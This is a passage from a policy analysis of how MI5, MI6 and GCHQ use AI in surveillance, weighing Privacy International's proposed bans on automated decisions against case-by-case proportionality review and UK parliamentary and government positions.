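That choice may itself count as a decision in law. In oral evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, Privacy International gave the civilian example of the Department for Work and Pensions using an algorithm to pick benefit claimants for investigation. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a German credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew heavily on it. The ruling concerned EU data protection law and doesn't bind British courts, but its logic would fit the ranking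 well, because an analyst who sees only 50 names is drawing very heavily on the model.

To be meaningfully involved, the analyst would need to know why each person ranked near the top and be free to reject any of them. The cut-off should also have a better basis than the number of files one person can read in a day.

Checking the people whom the model ranked low is harder. If the analyst reads 50 of the other 9,950 files at random and finds no recruits, then at the 95% confidence level up to about 6% of them, or nearly 600 people, could still be recruits. To lower that limit to 1%, the analyst would have to read about 300 files without finding a recruit. Each check would also intrude on somebody who had been ranked low and whom the analyst had no reason to suspect, so MI5 would do better to test the ranking on old cases whose outcome it knows.

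**An analyst approves each flag in ten seconds.** One analyst could then check the 60,000 flags from the earlier mass-screening example in about five weeks, so a busy agency would be under constant pressure to choose ten-second checks over hour-long ones. The analyst has an opportunity to reject each flag, which would probably be enough to take the decisions outside section 96.

An analyst can see within ten seconds that a threatening message is a quotation from a film, but nobody can judge that quickly whether six months of someone's phone calls suggest a plot. To judge that, the analyst would have to read the underlying calls and messages, not just the model's score and summary, and write down a reason for agreeing.

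An analyst who approves nearly every alert may still be reviewing them carefully, because the model might be right nearly every time. The agency could test the review by adding known false alarms to the queue. If the analyst approves 95 out of 100 of them, the review is catching very few of the model's mistakes. In the Bridges case on police facial recognition, the Court of Appeal accepted that an officer's check of each match was an important safeguard, but said that it did not satisfy the force's duty to look for bias, partly because people also make mistakes in identification.

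**A model decides whose data is collected next.** Under the Investigatory Powers Act, a model can't issue a warrant, and an agency needs the double lock to target a particular person's calls. Bulk interception leaves more room for a model to decide. GCHQ applies search terms to the traffic it intercepts, and a model that could add the email addresses of people abroad to those terms would be deciding whose messages GCHQ selects. The Grand Chamber wanted analysts to get internal approval before using search terms of this kind, so it would be strange to require less for software.

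Automated collection can also spread quickly. If a model adds a suspect's ten closest contacts, then ten contacts for each of those people, and then ten for each of the new people, it will have added 1,110 people, assuming no overlap. Most of them will be connected to the suspect only through a friend of a friend.

An officer might approve the rule once and let the model apply it. If that counted as meaningful human involvement, hardly any decision would count as automated, because somebody designs every automated system. Meaningful involvement would require an officer to consider each person before the agency starts collecting their data.

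Such a strict requirement would be hard to apply to cyber defence. LBC's *AI is 'unstoppable force' that the UK must harness for good* reports that GCHQ's planned national system would use AI agents at "machine speed". No officer could approve every suspicious connection it blocked. But blocking a connection for a few minutes hardly affects anyone significantly, so a sensible ban wouldn't cover it. Parliament could also let software preserve data that would otherwise disappear, provided nobody could open it until an officer had approved the collection.

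### Proposals from Parliament and campaigners

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament and several parties, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026. The report describes the law on AI as "patchy and confused" and calls for an AI Bill, a new regulator and bans on the most dangerous uses. The Committee had heard about AI that profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people, and about the scanning of faces in public without consent.

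Under the Committee's proposals, which Mondaq summarises in more detail, the bans might cover subliminal techniques, emotional inference, and inappropriate uses of profiling or biometric data, with the details left to a public consultation. High-risk systems would need approval before use. The government would also strengthen the rules on automated decisions so that people had enough information to challenge a decision effectively.

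The Committee's proposals overlap considerably with Privacy International's own list. Emotional inference is close to sentiment analysis, and a rule on profiling could restrict behavioural prediction. However, the Committee is more cautious about restricting prediction, because it objects to "inappropriate" profiling and would leave the definition of that term to a consultation.

Other proposals emphasise controls more than bans. *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for the Open Rights Group, proposes that the government authorise each public-sector system for specified uses only. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is more concerned with the companies that develop AI, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

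| Proposal | What it would stop | Other controls |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy International, September 2026 | Live biometric identification, sentiment analysis, behavioural prediction | Stronger data protection |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights | Subliminal techniques, emotional inference, inappropriate profiling or use of biometric data, AI that could escape human control | Prior approval of high-risk systems; a single regulator |
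| Mackenzie-Gray Scott | Uses beyond those authorised | Expiry dates for high-risk systems; regular audits; mandatory incident reports |
| Commons business committee | Training or deployment that a regulator judges too risky | Independent checks of developers' safety claims |

None of this would help much with MI5, MI6 and GCHQ if the new law exempted them, as equality law does. The summary of the Joint Committee's report mentions national security only once, to credit the government with reducing some of AI's risks in that area. The Committee's proposed Bill would apply across all sectors, but exemptions could still weaken it. Data protection law also applies to the agencies, but exemptions remove much of its effect.

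International law on AI has usually excluded national security. The Joint Committee urges the UK to set a timetable for ratifying the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, but states need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests. The EU's AI Act excludes systems that a state uses exclusively for national security. The UK could therefore adopt both sets of rules with almost no effect on its intelligence agencies.

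The Committee's rule about challenging decisions would also need to change. A person refused a benefit can use an explanation to contest the refusal, but MI5 cannot explain its decisions to a suspect under surveillance. Someone else would have to challenge them, most plausibly an IPCO inspector with access to the model and the file. This is also a reason to doubt that one AI regulator should cover every field. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, warn that a single body might apply the same rules to very different fields and lack specialist knowledge. They had sectors such as healthcare and legal services in mind, but the objection applies at least as strongly to secret intelligence.

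The Information Commissioner's Office told the Committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation". That may be right for a bank or a hospital, but it is harder to accept for MI5, whose certificate exempts it from much of that legislation and from most of the regulator's enforcement powers.

The government missed its mid-November deadline for replying to the Committee. In *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, Privacy International complained about the delay. It also joined other organisations in urging ministers to change course. When ministers replied, they did not commit to an AI Bill or a statutory oversight body, and said they would keep the present framework under review, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

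### The government's position

The government does not appear to have replied directly to Privacy International's report. The nearest thing to a reply is Security Minister Jarvis's speech to IPCO's conference, in which he said that much of the original criticism of bulk powers had been unfounded, and that Leveson and his office make sure every use of the Act is "necessary, proportionate, and lawful".

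Jarvis's main example was a man who had plotted to attack Britain's Jewish community and received a life sentence in January 2026. Data obtained under an agreement with the United States helped show that he had shared extreme terrorist material and wanted to carry out an attack. This is a good argument for letting investigators obtain data about a suspect. It has little bearing on automated decisions, because nothing in Jarvis's account suggests that a machine chose the suspect or that a ban on such decisions would have hindered the investigation.

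Jarvis did accept that the framework needs continued review as AI and other technologies change, according to EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026). The same article notes that IPCO recorded four serious errors in 2025 and had concerns about compliance at several public authorities. A promise of review leaves almost any future policy open, including the one Privacy International wants, but doesn't commit ministers to any of them.

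The agencies argue that they have to keep up with their adversaries. In her lecture in May, Anne Keast-Butler of GCHQ spoke of a "narrowing window" in which Britain and its allies could stay ahead. According to elbalad.news, MI5's Ken McCallum said in October that his staff who study what adversaries might do over the next five years are seeing those timescales shrink because of AI. He also said that terrorists had tried to use AI to improve their reconnaissance. The 2020 study that GCHQ commissioned had already concluded that British spies would need AI to counter hostile uses of it, according to ITPro.

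This is a strong argument for letting the agencies use AI, but not for letting them use it without a person in charge. A ban on automated decisions wouldn't stop GCHQ from using a model to translate intercepted messages faster. It would slow GCHQ down only where the agency wanted a machine to make a significant decision about someone by itself. No agency has said publicly that it needs to do that outside cyber defence.

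Ministers have also argued against AI legislation more generally. In December 2026 the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said that Britain could lose access to the best American models if it forced rules on AI companies, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. This is a serious objection to the proposal put to him, a law that would make developers submit their models for testing. It hardly applies to a rule requiring an officer to decide whom MI5 investigates, since that rule would place no requirements on the company that sold MI5 the model.

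Reynolds's colleague Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had sounded more open to new laws in a speech about AI threats. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, replied that the announcement contained no new regulatory power or timetable. Narayan's plans concerned cyber attacks and serious AI incidents, so they would do little about the agencies' own use of AI even if ministers carried them out.

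### A ban or a case-by-case test

The alternative to a ban is to rely on proportionality, which the Investigatory Powers Act already requires. The framework by Janjeva and colleagues was meant to support this approach by adding a layer of scrutiny to the existing approvals. An officer could reach a different answer for a kidnapping with only hours to act than for a routine search of travel records.

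This flexibility is valuable, but somebody has to use it well in each case, in secret and often under pressure. The people affected can't correct a bad judgement because they don't know about it, whereas a ban protects them without their having to do anything. This, rather than the general point that AI makes mistakes, is the best argument for prohibiting automated decisions in intelligence work. Someone under MI5's surveillance can't ask for a human review afterwards, as a bank's customer can, so a human has to be involved before the decision is made.

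Compliance with a ban would also be easier to check, at least in principle. IPCO's inspectors may find it very hard to decide whether a model's use was proportionate, but they can ask who approved the collection of a person's data, when, and what that officer had read.

An agency can comply with a ban on automated decisions by having someone click "approve" every ten seconds. Parliament would therefore have to require meaningful involvement, and someone would have to judge what counts as meaningful for each kind of decision. The ban would still require case-by-case judgement, but on whether an officer had properly considered an intrusion rather than whether it was justified overall, which is a narrower question and much easier for an outsider to answer.

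A ban on fully automated decisions would also leave much of what worries Privacy International unaddressed. The group writes that AI "plays a role" in targeting people and identifying suspects, and the ban wouldn't cover a tool that only plays a role. A biased ranking, or a summary that omits the innocent explanation, could still mislead a conscientious officer. To address these harms, the agencies need to test their models, and the first half of Privacy International's recommendations, on making safeguards more effective, matters more than the ban.

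The case for banning whole uses is weaker. If MI5 has lawfully intercepted messages between two people it has good reason to suspect of planning an attack, it is hard to see why a model should not help judge whether they are angry, joking or afraid. A rule against sentiment analysis would also be difficult to apply, since a competent summary of a furious letter has to include the writer's anger. The harm comes from running sentiment analysis on millions of people whom nobody suspects, and a law could prohibit that without banning the technique.

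Whether to ban behavioural prediction is harder to decide, because a forecast about an innocent person is so hard to disprove. The EU's AI Act offers a possible model, though it doesn't cover national security. It bans AI that predicts whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits, but allows AI to support a human assessment of someone already linked to a crime by objective, verifiable facts. A British version could forbid the agencies from opening an investigation into someone solely because of a prediction, but let them use the same tool on people they already had grounds to investigate.

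Mackenzie-Gray Scott offers a way to decide how strictly to regulate uses that don't warrant a ban. He sorts public-sector tasks by how much they vary from case to case and by whether an error could interfere with someone's human rights. Translating routine technical documents would rank low on both measures. Choosing whom to investigate would rank high on both, and his proposals for authorising each use and setting an expiry date would do the most good there. If GCHQ had permission to use a model for translation, it would need fresh permission before using the same model to look for suspects. An expiry date would also make someone review the model periodically, whereas the twelve-month warrant for a bulk personal dataset prompts a review only of the data.
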